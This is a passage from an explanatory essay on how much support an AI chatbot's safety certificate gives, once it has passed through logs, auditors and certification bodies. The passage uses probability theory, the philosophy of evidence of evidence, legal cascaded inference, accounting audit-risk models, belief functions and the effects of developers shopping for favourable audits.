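| The ace of spades or the jack of clubs | Ace of spades | Ace | +0.452 | 0 | −0.029 | +0.423 |
| Jack or higher, but not the ace of spades | Jack or higher | Ace | +0.173 | −0.050 | 0 | +0.123 |
| Two or three | Three or four | Two or four | +0.142 | −0.250 | +0.455 | +0.346 |

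Neither half is enough on its own. If the card is a diamond, learning that it is not a heart doesn't change the chance that it is red, because all diamonds are red. If it is not a diamond, that chance falls to zero, because hearts are the only other red cards. With the 15 cards in the next row, it is the other way round. If the card is a spade, learning that it is in this group makes no difference, because all spades are black. If it is not a spade, the chance of red falls from 2 in 3 to 1 in 14.

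The remaining rows show that support can pass when the condition fails. "The ace of spades or the jack of clubs" rules out three aces, which counts against an ace if the card is not the ace of spades. But it also raises the chance of the ace of spades from 1 in 52 to 1 in 2, which has a far larger effect. When weak screening-off fails, support is no longer guaranteed, but a reader still has to estimate the terms before deciding that E is worthless.

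### The no-defeaters alternative

Tal and Comesaña accept that weak screening-off works, but they object that it does so "by brute force", with no explanation of why it should matter to the evidence. They also object that it excludes cases in which support does pass, such as their two examples in the table.

They propose to use the notion of a defeater instead. Suppose R supports S. E is a defeater for that support if R and E together do not support S. Their condition is that E must not be a defeater, or in symbols:

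Pr(S|R and E) > Pr(S)

This condition is easier to satisfy than the favourable half of weak screening-off, because E may weaken the support R gives S as long as some remains. Tal and Comesaña drop the unfavourable half. They argue that the cases that depended on it do not affect their version of the principle, but they only conjecture that the unfavourable half needs no replacement.

The no-defeaters condition identifies the lenient firm's name as a defeater in the original example, because the systems that firm passed are less likely to be safe than systems in general. But in the variant where the two firms have equally safe clients, 69% of the systems the lenient firm passed are safe, so a pass from it still supports safety and there is no defeater. Yet learning the firm's name raises the probability of a pass without raising the probability of safety. The no-defeaters condition is therefore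 not enough for a reader who wants to reason through a particular auditor's report.

Roche argues from the theorem that any sufficient condition has to stop the case terms from cancelling the report term. Weak screening-off does so by keeping both case terms from being negative. He offers this as the explanation that Tal and Comesaña wanted. He agrees that his condition is not necessary but replies that theirs isn't either. In the two-or-three example, R and E together mean that the card is a three, which rules out "two or four". E is therefore a defeater, but it still raises the probability of "two or four" from 2/13 to 1/2.

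A condition that fails for cards might still hold when R is itself about evidence, so Roche returns to John and the meeting. This time you know John's record. Scaled up from Roche's fractions to 540 propositions, it is:

| | True | False | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| John is confident and has good evidence | 324 | 36 | 360 |
| John is confident without good evidence | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| John is not confident and lacks good evidence | 135 | 5 | 140 |
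| Total | 459 | 81 | 540 |

You treat "the meeting is at 3:30" as a random member of this collection, so the claim's initial probability is 459 in 540, or 85%. Learning that John is confident raises the probability that he has good evidence from 67% to 90%. Good evidence raises the probability of the claim from 85% to 90%, and also learning that John is confident leaves it at 90%. Both links hold and there is no defeater. But John's confidence alone lowers the probability of the claim from 85% to 81%, because only 324 of the 400 propositions he is confident of are true.

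In the theorem, the report term is +0.035, the favourable-case term is zero and the unfavourable-case term is −0.075, for a total of −0.04. In most cases where his evidence fell short, Roche's earlier John was nearly justified in being confident. This John is always wrong in such cases, while nearly everything he is not confident of is true. Such a record is unusual, but the no-defeaters condition permits it.

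It is less clear whether the example refutes Tal and Comesaña's exact principle. Their principle is about the proposition that there is some true evidence of a given strength for the claim. Roche argues that, in this example, this proposition amounts to John's having good evidence. He considers every proposition built from E, R and S, and finds that only those equivalent to R raise the probability of the claim by exactly 0.05.

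McCutcheon, in *On a No Defeat Evidence Principle of Tal and Comesaña*, reads "evidence of a given strength" as evidence of at least that strength, and on this reading Roche's example fails. Some true proposition will always support the claim that the meeting is at 3:30 strongly enough, even if John is confident and wrong. One such proposition is "either the meeting is at 3:30, or John is confident of it without good evidence and is wrong", which by itself makes the claim 92% probable. John's confidence cannot be evidence that such a proposition exists if we were already certain that one does.

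McCutcheon also rejects Moretti's attempted counterexample, which uses two unrelated propositions, that Aristotle used to snore and that there is a mouse in my house. Aristotle's snoring supports the conjunction of the two, and the conjunction entails that there is a mouse. Moretti concludes that the snoring is evidence that there is evidence of a mouse, though it is not evidence of a mouse. Eder and Brössel's spade example builds on this argument and has the same flaw. McCutcheon gives the snoring a probability of 2/3 and the mouse 1/2, works out what the existence of true evidence of a mouse amounts to at each level of strength, and finds that the snoring doesn't support the existence of such evidence at any level.

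McCutcheon then refutes the principle with a lottery. A machine draws one of five balls, v, w, x, y and z, with probabilities of 1/8, 1/8, 1/8, 2/8 and 3/8. The claim S is that the ball is v or w, which has a probability of 1/4. E is that the ball is w, x or y.

The proposition that some truth makes S at least 2/3 probable is true exactly when the ball is v, w or x. In those cases, "it is v, w or x" is such a truth. If the ball is y or z, there is none, because these balls are too probable. Even "it is v, w or y" makes S only 1/2 probable. E raises the proposition's probability from 3/8 to 1/2. E is not a defeater, since E and the proposition together leave only w and x, which makes S 1/2 probable. But E alone leaves the probability of S at 1/4.

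E reduces the support from 2/3 to 1/2, and the resulting loss in the favourable-case term (−1/12) exactly cancels the gain through the report term (+1/12). Roche's example works because the principle doesn't require the unfavourable half of screening-off, and McCutcheon's works because the principle allows E to weaken the support without destroying it. Roche's example defeats the principle if "strength" means exact strength, and McCutcheon's defeats it if "strength" means minimum strength. McCutcheon adds that if no single outcome has a positive probability, as when a machine picks a point on a line, there is always a true proposition that supports the claim as strongly as we like. E then cannot make the existence of such a proposition more probable, so the principle never applies.

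Tal and Comesaña could still say that defeaters explain most failures better than inequalities do. They anticipate an objection, adapted from Kotzen, that their condition is uninformative because applying it requires already knowing how E bears on S. One of their answers is that such principles need not help anybody find out whether evidence of evidence is evidence, but should explain why it is not in a case where we already know that it is not. This is a fair aim for a philosophical account, but someone holding a certificate does not yet know the answer. Their other answer, which is more useful here, is that we can learn whether caffeine gives us headaches by seeing what happens when we take it with sugar or with cream. Similarly, a reader may find it easier to judge E together with a known verdict than to judge E alone.

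### Treating the auditor as a reasoner

Eder and Brössel treat evidence of evidence as information about a person's epistemic state, which they call higher-order evidence, and ask when it should change our confidence. In the version they favour, you learn that someone else has evidence you lack and that it makes them more confident of the claim than you are. This excludes the case where you learn that Ann has evidence that Ben will come to your party, but you and Ann have exactly the same evidence.

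If everybody's evidence is true and you and another person reason in the same way, you should adopt that person's degree of confidence when they have all your evidence and more, just as you would defer to your better-informed future self. An auditor who has read the logs and everything the regulator has read would be in this position relative to the regulator.

More often each person has something that the other lacks. The auditor has seen the logs, for example, but the regulator has complaints from users that the auditor never saw. Eder and Brössel show that the result then depends on three things. Two are how strongly each body of evidence supports the claim. The other is how well the two fit together if the claim is true, compared with how well they fit if it is false. Their formula adds logarithms, which is equivalent to multiplying likelihood ratios:

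combined ratio = ratio for your evidence × ratio for theirs × ratio of fit

In their example of a good fit, two lazy referees assess a research project. One reads only the publications and the other looks only at everything else. If both judge the project favourably, each should become considerably more confident, because such different evidence would be unlikely to agree unless the project had gone well.

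In a hypothetical case of bad fit, a detective named Melina has evidence that points to Lefty. A second detective, who has been working with the chief of police, reports evidence against Righty. Melina knows that the chief is having a secret affair with Lefty. If Lefty is guilty, she would expect the chief to produce misleading evidence against Righty, so the report gives her no reason to change her mind.

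These assumptions are a problem for a reader of audits because they remove two of the main worries, that the logs are false and that the auditor reasons badly. Eder and Brössel recognise how much depends on shared reasoning. A patient often has more evidence than the physician about where the ankle hurts and how it bent, but physicians rarely adopt their patients' conclusions. Likewise, the developer usually has more evidence about a chatbot than anyone else in the chain, but that is no reason for a regulator to adopt the developer's confidence in the chatbot. Shogenji's theorem needs neither assumption. False logs and poor reasoning only affect the probabilities we put into it.

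The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "higher-order evidence" more broadly, for evidence about a person's rational capacities, performance or evidential situation. In its main example, a pilot, Aisha, calculates from her gauges that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She then realises that at her altitude, lack of oxygen impairs reasoning and pilots get such calculations right only half the time. Philosophers disagree about whether she should become less confident about the fuel. Her gauges still support her conclusion, but she has reason to doubt that she read them correctly.

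Someone on the ground who has heard only Aisha's radio message faces no such puzzle. If pilots at that altitude are as likely to say "enough fuel" when they are short as when they are not, the message has a likelihood ratio of 1 and provides no evidence about her fuel. Someone who reads only an auditor's conclusion is in the same position. News that the auditor was exhausted is ordinary evidence about how strongly a favourable report supports its conclusion, and it belongs in the favourable-case term.

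### Two questions for a reader

Readers of audits rarely have figures for all these probabilities. But they can check that E makes a favourable report more probable and that a favourable report supports the claim, and then ask two questions:

- If I already knew that the report was favourable, would learning E make me trust the system less?
- If I already knew that it was not, would learning E make me trust the system less?

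If both answers are no, weak screening-off holds and E supports the claim. If either answer is yes, E may still support it, but the reader has to estimate whether the loss exceeds the gain. These are typical answers for four kinds of evidence.

| What the reader learns | Is a favourable report more probable? | Less trust if the report was favourable? | Less trust if it was not? |
|---|---|---|---|
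| The auditor has an accreditation for competence | Perhaps slightly | No | Yes |
| The developer's summary gives a good result | Yes | Usually not | Yes |
| The auditor gets most of its income from the developer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A leaked draft reaches a favourable conclusion | Yes | Not if it mentions no faults | Usually not |

Accreditation makes both favourable and unfavourable verdicts more believable. Suppose accredited and unaccredited auditors each examine 100 systems, of which 60 are safe. The accredited auditors pass 54 safe systems and 4 unsafe ones, while the unaccredited auditors pass 42 safe systems and 12 unsafe ones. Learning that the auditor is accredited raises the probability of a pass from 56% to 58%, but the system remains 60% likely to be safe. The gains through the report term (+0.012) and in the favourable case (+0.043) exactly offset the loss in the unfavourable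 case (−0.055). If the reader already knows that the system passed, only the favourable case matters, and learning of the accreditation raises the probability of safety from 86% to 93%.

A developer's accurate summary of a favourable report does not count against the system, though it might if it reveals that the test was unexpectedly narrow. If the developer presents a report as favourable when it was not, that is a bad sign about the system too. Suppose that, in the second John's record, developers advertise a favourable audit for 400 of the 540 systems. The advertisement is true for 360 systems, of which 324 meet the claim, and false for the other 40, none of which do. Of the 140 systems with no advertisement and no favourable report, 135 meet the claim, perhaps because they are simple products that nobody thought worth auditing. An advertisement then lowers the probability of the claim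 from 85% to 81%.

The unfavourable-case term can never subtract more than the probability that the report was not favourable. If the auditor has to approve the summary before publication, and this reduces the chance of a false summary to 1 in 100, the term can subtract at most one percentage point. A reader who cannot rule out misrepresentation by judging the developer's character may be able to do so by asking the auditor.

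Developers commonly pay for their own audits, so learning only that a developer paid its auditor may change nothing. But if the auditor would go out of business without this developer, a favourable report is more probable and is weaker evidence of safety. An unfavourable report is then stronger evidence against the system, because even an auditor with so much to lose did not pass it. If dependent auditors behave like the lenient firm, and their clients are as safe as anyone else's, the report term is +0.101 and the case terms are −0.075 and −0.026, which sum to zero. If their clients are less safe, this payment relation counts against the system even though it makes a pass more likely.

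Suppose someone leaks a draft from the second week of the audit that concludes in favour of the system and mentions no faults. If the final report was also favourable, the draft adds little. If the final report was unfavourable, the draft suggests that the auditor came close to passing the system, so the reader has no reason to trust the system less than after any other unfavourable report. The draft is like the confidence of Roche's original John, whose evidence is usually nearly good enough even when it falls short. It passes both questions and supports the claim.

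The answer changes if the draft also records that the chatbot disclosed a customer's address when someone asked in Portuguese. The favourable conclusion still makes a favourable final report more probable, but if that report was favourable, the reader has to ask whether the developer fixed the fault or the auditor overlooked it. Suppose the draft raises the probability of a favourable report from 73% to 90%, and a favourable report matters as much as it did for the strict and lenient firms together. The gain through the report term is then about 7 percentage points, which would be cancelled if the Portuguese conversation made the reader 8 points less confident in a system with a favourable report.

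## Calculating how much support is left at the end of the chain

A reader who can answer "no" to both questions knows that the certificate supports the system claim, but not how strongly. The strength of the support depends mostly on how often each party in the chain produces a favourable result when it should not.

### Three links from even odds

The chain runs from the system to the logs, then to the auditor's report, then to the certificate. We assume strict screening-off at each link, so the auditor responds only to the logs and the certification body responds only to the report. All the percentages below are hypothetical.

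| Signal | Probability if the previous step was good | Probability if it was not | Ratio for this link alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logs | 95% if the claim is true | 30% if the claim is false | 3.17 |
| Favourable report | 95% on clean logs | 20% on other logs | 4.75 |
| Certificate | 98% on a favourable report | 10% otherwise | 9.8 |

The reader starts at even odds, so picture 20,000 systems, half of which meet the claim.

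| Systems with... | Claim true | Claim false | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no signal yet | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 50% |
| clean logs | 9,500 | 3,000 | 3.17 | 76% |
| a favourable report | 9,125 | 4,250 | 2.15 | 68% |
| a certificate | 9,030 | 4,740 | 1.91 | 66% |

The number of bad systems that get a favorable result grows at each link. The auditor passes 2,850 of the 3,000 bad systems with clean logs and 1,400 of the 7,000 whose logs show a breach, for a total of 4,250. The certification body then adds mistakes of its own. Someone who read a system's logs and found them clean would be 76% confident in the claim, but someone who has only the certificate should be 66% confident.

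Only the logging software in this chain has observed the system, so the logs, the report and the certificate are not three independent pieces of evidence about it. Multiplying their ratios as if they were would give 3.17 × 4.75 × 9.8, or about 147, and a probability above 99%. That calculation would be right if three parties had each examined the system and their errors were unrelated.

### Multiplying the gaps

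The links' gaps multiply along the chain. A link's gap is the difference between the two probabilities in its row of the first table. The gaps are 0.65, 0.75 and 0.88.

To see why, start with the auditor. Any system has at least a 20% chance of a favourable report, and clean logs add 75 percentage points to that chance:

```
Pr(R|S)  = 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.75 = 0.9125
Pr(R|¬S) = 0.20 + 0.30 × 0.75 = 0.425
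```

When we subtract the second line from the first, the 0.20 cancels, and what remains is (0.95 − 0.30) × 0.75. In general:

```
Pr(R|S) − Pr(R|¬S) = [Pr(L|S) − Pr(L|¬S)] · [Pr(R|L) − Pr(R|¬L)]
```

The same step for the certificate multiplies the result by 0.88, so the final gap is 0.65 × 0.75 × 0.88 = 0.429. This matches the second table, where 90.3% of good systems and 47.4% of bad ones get a certificate.

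If every gap is positive, their product is positive too and the certificate supports the claim, as Shogenji's theorem already implied. A single gap of zero makes the product zero, so the certificate gives no support however good the other links are. *Serial evidence schemes*, from the University of Dundee, describes the same problem with physical evidence in forensic science, where one trace connects a suspect to an object and another connects that object to a second one. Without the second trace, nothing connects the suspect to the crime.

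Because gaps multiply, their logarithms add. In *The Mathematics of Questions*, O'Flanagan (2025) calls the negative logarithm of a closely related gap "doubt". That gap equals this one when a link is equally reliable in both directions. Measured by logarithms, about half of the loss in the example occurs at the logs, a third at the report and the rest at the certificate. A regulator with money to improve one link should probably spend it on the logs.

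### Cascaded inference in the study of legal evidence

This analysis comes from research on courtroom evidence. Schum (1999), in *Inference Networks and the Evaluation of Evidence*, recalls that in the 1960s he and his colleagues called reasoning through several uncertain steps "cascaded inference". The American evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore had called it "catenated" and had been drawing charts of it since 1913.

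A witness plays the part of the auditor. When a witness says that the defendant was at the scene, the jury first has to judge whether the defendant was there, and then what being there implies about guilt. Schum and Martin, in *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence*, blame much confusion in earlier work on a failure to distinguish testimony about an event from the event itself. For a single witness, Schum gives a formula that fits an auditor equally well:

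```
                 Pr(L|S)  · (h − f) + f
ratio for R  =  ------------------------
                 Pr(L|¬S) · (h − f) + f
```

Here h is the probability of a favourable report on clean logs (the hit rate), and f is the probability of a favourable report on other logs (the false-positive rate).

Schum and the statistician Jay Kadane applied such formulas to the trial of Nicola Sacco and Bartolomeo Vanzetti, whom a Massachusetts jury convicted in 1921 of murdering a payroll guard. A factory worker named Pelser testified that he had looked out a window and seen Sacco at the scene. Another worker testified that Pelser had dived under a workbench when the shooting started. Where Pelser was hiding greatly affects his hit and false-positive rates, though it has no direct bearing on who shot the guard. Schum calls such testimony ancillary evidence, meaning evidence about the strength of other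 evidence. News that an auditor skipped half of the planned tests is also ancillary evidence. It changes h and f, and the formula then shows how much support the report still provides.

### Why a perfect auditor cannot beat 3.17

If the auditor never passes logs that show a breach, f is zero and h cancels from the top and bottom of the formula. The ratio is then 0.95 ÷ 0.30, or 3.17, the same as for the logs. If f is above zero, the formula adds the same amount to the top and bottom, which brings the ratio closer to 1. A report based only on these logs can therefore have a ratio of at most 3.17, whatever the auditor's skill or fee.

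An auditor who passes only half of the clean logs, and none of the others, also reaches this ceiling of 3.17. The auditor affects the strength of a favourable report only through the ratio of f to h. Schum and Martin observe that a witness with poor eyesight who is reluctant to testify can be worth as much as a sharp-eyed witness who is eager to. Similarly, a favourable report has a likelihood ratio of 2.3 whether it comes from an auditor who passes 30% of clean logs and 5% of the others or from one who passes 96% and 16%. The second auditor is much better at telling the two kinds of log apart, with a gap between pass rates of 0.80 against 0.25, but this makes only the unfavourable reports stronger evidence.

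The ceiling applies to every link, so even with flawless logs the final ratio cannot exceed the auditor's own ratio of 4.75 or the certification body's 9.8. Schum and Martin note that, as in the proverb, a chain can't be stronger than its weakest link under full conditional independence (strict screening-off at every step). It is usually weaker, as in the fall from 3.17 to 1.91. They add that the position of the weak link does not matter. This is exactly true of the gap, because the order of multiplication makes no difference, and nearly true of the ratio here. Swapping the logs' percentages with the report's would change the report's ratio only from 2.15 to 2.13.

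Position matters much more when a signal is rare. Suppose the developer could log either of two tests. Good systems pass the easier one 40% of the time and bad systems 10%, while the pass rates for the harder one are 4% and 1%. Both tests have a ratio of 4, but when the auditor with the 20% false-positive rate reports a pass, the ratio falls to 1.82 for the easier test and 1.11 for the harder one. So few systems pass the harder test that most favourable reports are mistakes about systems that failed it. Schum and Martin say that the rarer the event, the more credible its reporter may have to be, so a developer who cites a very hard test needs an auditor with a very low false-positive rate.

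An auditor's occasional mistakes can also greatly weaken the support from very good logs. If 95% of good systems and only 1 in 1,000 bad ones have clean logs, clean logs have a ratio of 950. If the auditor passes 95% of clean logs and 1% of the others, a pass has a ratio of 83. With the original logs, passing 1% of the others would reduce the ratio only from 3.17 to 3.09. Schum found many surprising results like this by varying one probability at a time.

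### When the reader has doubts about the auditor

The calculation so far takes the auditor's error rates as known. A reader might instead think there is a 20% chance that this auditor passes everything and an 80% chance that the original figures are right. The probability of a favourable report then becomes 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 100% = 96% on clean logs and 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 100% = 36% on other logs. The report's ratio falls from 2.15 to 1.72, and the certificate's from 1.91 to 1.60. The certificate now raises the probability of the claim from 50% to only 61%.

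Averaging the ratios themselves, 0.8 × 2.15 + 0.2 × 1, would give 1.92, which is too high. An auditor who passes everything issues favourable reports more often than one who doesn't, so a favourable report raises the chance that the auditor passes everything, in this example from 20% to 27%. A single unfavourable report by the same auditor on any system would rule out that possibility, so readers have reason to ask whether the auditor has ever failed a system.

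The calculation also assumes that good and bad developers are equally likely to have hired such an auditor. If bad developers are more likely to hire one, the report is even weaker evidence.

### High probability decays too

Some readers care less about the ratio than about whether each step is probable enough to rely on. A favourable report makes it 90% probable that the logs are clean, say, and clean logs make the claim 90% probable. Under strict screening-off:

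```
Pr(S|R) = Pr(L|R) · Pr(S|L) + Pr(¬L|R) · Pr(S|¬L)
        = 0.90 × 0.90      + 0.10 × Pr(S|¬L)
```

The first product is 0.81. The second is between 0 and 0.10, depending on how often the claim is true when the logs aren't clean, so the claim's probability is at least 81%. With three links at 90% each, the minimum falls to about 73%, and with seven it falls below 50%. To keep the minimum at 90% after three links, each link would have to be about 96.5%. Without screening-off, these link probabilities don't guarantee any minimum.

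In the worked chain, a certificate makes a favourable report 95% probable, a favourable report makes clean logs 89% probable, and clean logs make the claim 76% probable. The product is 64%, slightly below the true figure of 66%, because it omits the few good systems that get a certificate despite an unfavourable report or unclean logs. Every step is more probable than not, and so is the conclusion, but a regulator who checked only that each step looked "likely" could easily miss how far the probability had fallen. Schum and Martin mention that some courts guard against this in civil cases by requiring stronger proof at some stages of an inference than at others.

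### The accountants' audit risk model

Financial auditors have a formula that looks made for this problem:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Audit risk is the chance that the auditor approves accounts containing a material misstatement, meaning one large enough to matter to people who use the accounts. Inherent risk is how susceptible an item in the accounts is to such a misstatement, ignoring the company's controls. PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 8* defines control risk as the risk that those controls will fail to prevent or detect the misstatement in time. Detection risk is the risk that the auditor's own procedures will miss it.

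The formula helps auditors decide how much work to do. With an inherent risk of 50% and a control risk of 40%, an auditor who wants an audit risk of at most 5% can accept a detection risk of 25%. If the controls are useless, the control risk is 100%, and the auditor has to reduce detection risk to 10%. Under PCAOB's *AS 1101*, a higher risk of misstatement likewise requires a lower detection risk, and therefore more evidence from the auditor's own procedures. A newer American standard, SAS 145, still treats the risk of misstatement as the product of inherent and control risk, according to TSCPA's *Enhanced Auditor Guidance for Identifying and Assessing the Risk of Material Misstatement*.

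In the worked chain, 4,250 of the 13,375 systems with a favourable report fail the claim, or 32%. Someone applying the formula to the same chain could get a misleadingly low 3%, by multiplying an inherent risk of 50%, a control risk of 30% (bad systems with clean logs) and a detection risk of 20% (unclean logs that the auditor passes).

Most of the difference arises because the auditor's 20% applies only to logs that show a breach. When a bad system has clean logs, the auditor has nothing to find and passes it 95% of the time. The accountants' model assumes that the auditor gets a fresh chance to catch whatever the controls missed. This is often reasonable in accounting, where auditors examine transactions and balances directly.

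A log also differs from a control, because a working control prevents a misstatement or leads someone to correct it, whereas recording a data leak in a log does not fix it. The formula therefore omits the 1,400 bad systems whose logs showed a breach that the auditor overlooked or excused. Even a correct figure for audit risk is a share of all audits, but a reader with a favourable report wants to know the share of favourable reports that are wrong, which is larger.

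The formula works much better if the auditor tests the system directly. Suppose the auditor passes a system only if its logs are clean and the auditor's own tests find no fault. Those tests miss 20% of bad systems and wrongly flag 5% of good ones, independently of the logs. The auditor then passes 9,025 good systems and 600 bad ones. The 600 are 3% of all 20,000 systems, as the formula predicts, and about 6% of those that passed. The favourable report now has a ratio of 15 instead of 2.15, with the same 5% and 20% error rates as before. An extra party in the chain reduces the risk if it examines the system, but adds errors if it only reads the previous party's report.

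### Belief functions

Rajendra Srivastava and Glenn Shafer objected in 1992 to treating these risks as probabilities. Before looking at any evidence, an auditor might cautiously set inherent and control risk at 100%. If these were probabilities, the auditor would be certain of a misstatement, and no later evidence could change that. Yet with a detection risk of 5%, the formula gives an audit risk of 5%. *Audit Risk Formula with Mixed Evidence* explains that they instead read each risk as the "plausibility" of a misstatement. Plausibility measures how far we lack evidence against something, so 100% means only that the auditor has no evidence against a misstatement yet.

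Their alternative uses belief functions, a theory that keeps evidence for a claim separate from evidence against it. Shafer, quoted in lecture slides from Linköping University, explains that the theory lets us base degrees of belief about one question on probabilities for a related question. For an audit, the related question is whether the auditor is reliable. A reader who is 80% sure of the auditor has a belief of 0.8 that the logs are clean. The other 0.2 does not count as belief that they contain a breach, since an unreliable report is not evidence either way. If the reader is also 70% sure that clean logs would show the claim to be true, and the two doubts are unrelated, the belief in the claim is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The belief that the claim is false is zero, and the plausibility that it is false is 0.44. Srivastava and Mock apply this approach to cascaded inference about a company's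 internal controls in *Belief functions in accounting behavioral research* (2000).

The theory is attractive to a reader who has no idea what proportion of systems meet the claim, because it does not require a starting probability. It can also describe evidence with more links than the accountants' formula allows. Srivastava (1996), in *An Expert System Approach to Audit Planning and Evaluation*, notes that audit evidence generally forms a network, while the standard behind the formula gives it a simple structure. But the formulas that Srivastava and Shafer derived assume that the evidence branches like a tree and that all of it is favourable.

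Under these assumptions, a developer benefits when only good news reaches the reader, because the belief that the system is unsafe then stays at zero, even if nobody in the chain looked for bad news. A belief of 0.56 also does not reflect how rare good systems are. If only 5% of chatbots meet the claim, a certificate with a ratio of 1.91 raises the probability to about 9%, so a buyer who mistook 0.56 for a probability would greatly overestimate the chance that the chatbot meets the claim. The reader could add the 5% as further evidence, but it would count against the claim, and the simple formulas exclude such evidence.

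### Finding the numbers, or managing without them

Few audit reports include hit and false-positive rates, but some of these rates can be measured. A regulator could plant known breaches in a test copy of the system and count how many reach the logs, or give the auditor logs with planted breaches and count how many the auditor reports. Small trials can't establish very low error rates. An auditor who catches all 30 planted breaches might still miss nearly 1 in 10 over the long run, at the usual 95% confidence level. An auditor who recognises the trial may also work harder than usual.

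For a single past event, there may be no frequencies to count. Schum and Kadane had none for the witnesses in the Sacco case, so they based their probabilities on ancillary evidence, which made up 231 of their 395 items. A reader of audits can likewise base probabilities on facts about the auditor's access, time and income.

Such judgements seem to be more dependable when people make them one step at a time. Schum and Martin had 20 people assess the evidence in 12 cases in several ways, from one overall judgement per case to 332 detailed probabilities about individual steps. The overall judgement favoured the same side as the detailed ones only 65% of the time. When people gave one judgement per witness and a second witness contradicted the first, they ignored the second testimony or counted it as agreement nearly half the time. Their detailed probabilities for the same testimony put it on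 the correct side. The experiment measured consistency rather than accuracy, but it is a reason to estimate each link before judging the whole chain.

Rough ranges are often enough. The next table changes one percentage in the worked chain at a time and keeps the others fixed.

| Uncertain percentage | Original value | Range | Probability of the claim after a certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad systems with clean logs | 30% | 10% to 60% | 73% to 57% |
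| Unclean logs that the auditor passes | 20% | 5% to 50% | 70% to 58% |
| Unfavourable reports that get a certificate | 10% | 2% to 30% | 68% to 61% |

The probability is 85% if all three take their best values and 53% if all three take their worst. A reader who would accept the system at 50% therefore needs no more evidence, but one who needs 70% has to learn more. Judging by the table, the logs are probably the best place to start.

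It may be easier still to work backwards from the decision. To reach 70% from even odds, the certificate needs a ratio of 2.33, which it has if the other figures are unchanged and no more than about 17% of bad systems produce clean logs. The regulator then has to judge only whether a bad system would produce clean logs more or less often than one time in six.

A regulator who starts at even odds and wants to reach 90% needs a likelihood ratio of 9. The auditor's ratio of 4.75 limits the whole chain to 83%, so better logs alone cannot be enough. With the original ratio of 1.91, the regulator would have to start at about 83% for the certificate to raise the probability to 90%.

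## Checking who chose the auditor and which reports were released

The calculations so far assume one auditor, whose report would have reached the reader whatever it concluded. In practice, the developer often picks the auditor and decides whether anyone outside the company sees the result. The report that the reader receives can then be weak evidence even if every auditor is competent and sincere.

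### The best of several audits

Suppose an auditor passes 90% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones, so that a favourable report has a likelihood ratio of 4.5. A developer hires three such auditors, whose mistakes are unrelated, to examine the same system. The developer reads all three reports and publishes one favourable report, if there is any.

The reader has learned only that at least one of the three auditors passed the system. An unsafe system fails all three audits with a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51.2%, so it gets at least one pass 48.8% of the time. For k audits:

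```
Pr(at least one pass | safe)   = 1 − 0.1^k
Pr(at least one pass | unsafe) = 1 − 0.8^k
```

| Audits (k) | Safe systems with a pass | Unsafe systems with a pass | Likelihood ratio | Probability of safety, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 20% | 4.5 | 82% |
| 2 | 99% | 36% | 2.75 | 73% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 48.8% | 2.05 | 67% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 67.2% | 1.49 | 60% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 89.3% | 1.12 | 53% |

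With ten audits, nearly every unsafe system has at least one favourable report, although no auditor has written anything false. As with the playing cards, learning that a particular auditor passed the system is different evidence from learning that at least one auditor did.

The ratio of 2.05 for three audits is an average over very different situations. Here are the possible results for 1,000 safe and 1,000 unsafe systems.

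| Passes out of three | Safe systems | Unsafe systems | Probability of safety if the reader knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 729 | 8 | 99% |
| 2 | 243 | 96 | 72% |
| 1 | 27 | 384 | 7% |
| 0 (nothing published) | 1 | 512 | 0.2% |

Of the 488 unsafe systems with a published report, 384 failed the two other audits. A reader who knew that a system had failed both of those audits would be almost certain that it was unsafe.

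A thrifty developer would hire one auditor at a time and stop at the first pass. If the developer was willing to pay for three audits, the ratio is still 2.05 for a reader who knows only that a favourable report exists. If the reader learns that the published audit was the first, the ratio returns to 4.5, however many more the developer would have paid for. If it was the second, the system must have failed the first audit, so the ratio is (0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.8 × 0.2), or 0.56, and the two results together count against the system.

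Strict auditors limit the damage: if they pass only 2% of unsafe systems, the best of five audits still has a ratio of about 10, down from 45 for a single audit. Agreement among auditors also limits the damage, because a developer gains nothing from a second opinion that always matches the first. Shopping around helps a developer most when auditors are lenient and their verdicts vary, which is likely in a young field without settled standards.

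### What the reader needs to find out

To correct for selection, a reader has to know how many audits the developer began, including any it cancelled halfway and any informal approach in which an auditor hinted at the likely verdict. A reader who thinks one audit and five audits are equally likely should use a ratio of 2.18, assuming that safe and unsafe developers are equally likely to commission five. A reader who starts at even odds and needs to reach 70% can accept the report only if there were at most two audits.

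The reader should also ask who could stop or change the report. If there was only one audit, a veto over publication does not weaken a favourable report, since the developer would have released it anyway. But a power to change the conclusions does weaken it. For example, if an auditor would otherwise pass 90% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones, and the developer can talk the auditor into reversing a quarter of unfavourable drafts, the pass rates rise to 92.5% and 40%, and the ratio between them falls from 4.5 to 2.3.

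Selection can also happen inside a single audit. If one auditor runs three unrelated sets of tests, each with the original pass rates, and the developer's summary quotes only a favourable set, the arithmetic is the same as for three auditors. The reader therefore needs to know what the summary left out.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that an oversight body could run a public tracker showing each company's lead auditor and recent audit conclusions. The tracker would expose discarded audits only if it listed every audit when that audit began, before anyone knew the result.

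### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when companies choose their own auditors comes from a two-year field experiment on factories in Gujarat, India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's environmental regulator and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996 Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant hires and pays an auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the plant and the regulator. The written rules looked strict. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify an auditor for inaccurate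 reports.

Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the sample, cost about 40,000. So some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly selected about half of them for a new system and left the rest, the control group, under the old one. The new system changed four things:

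- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
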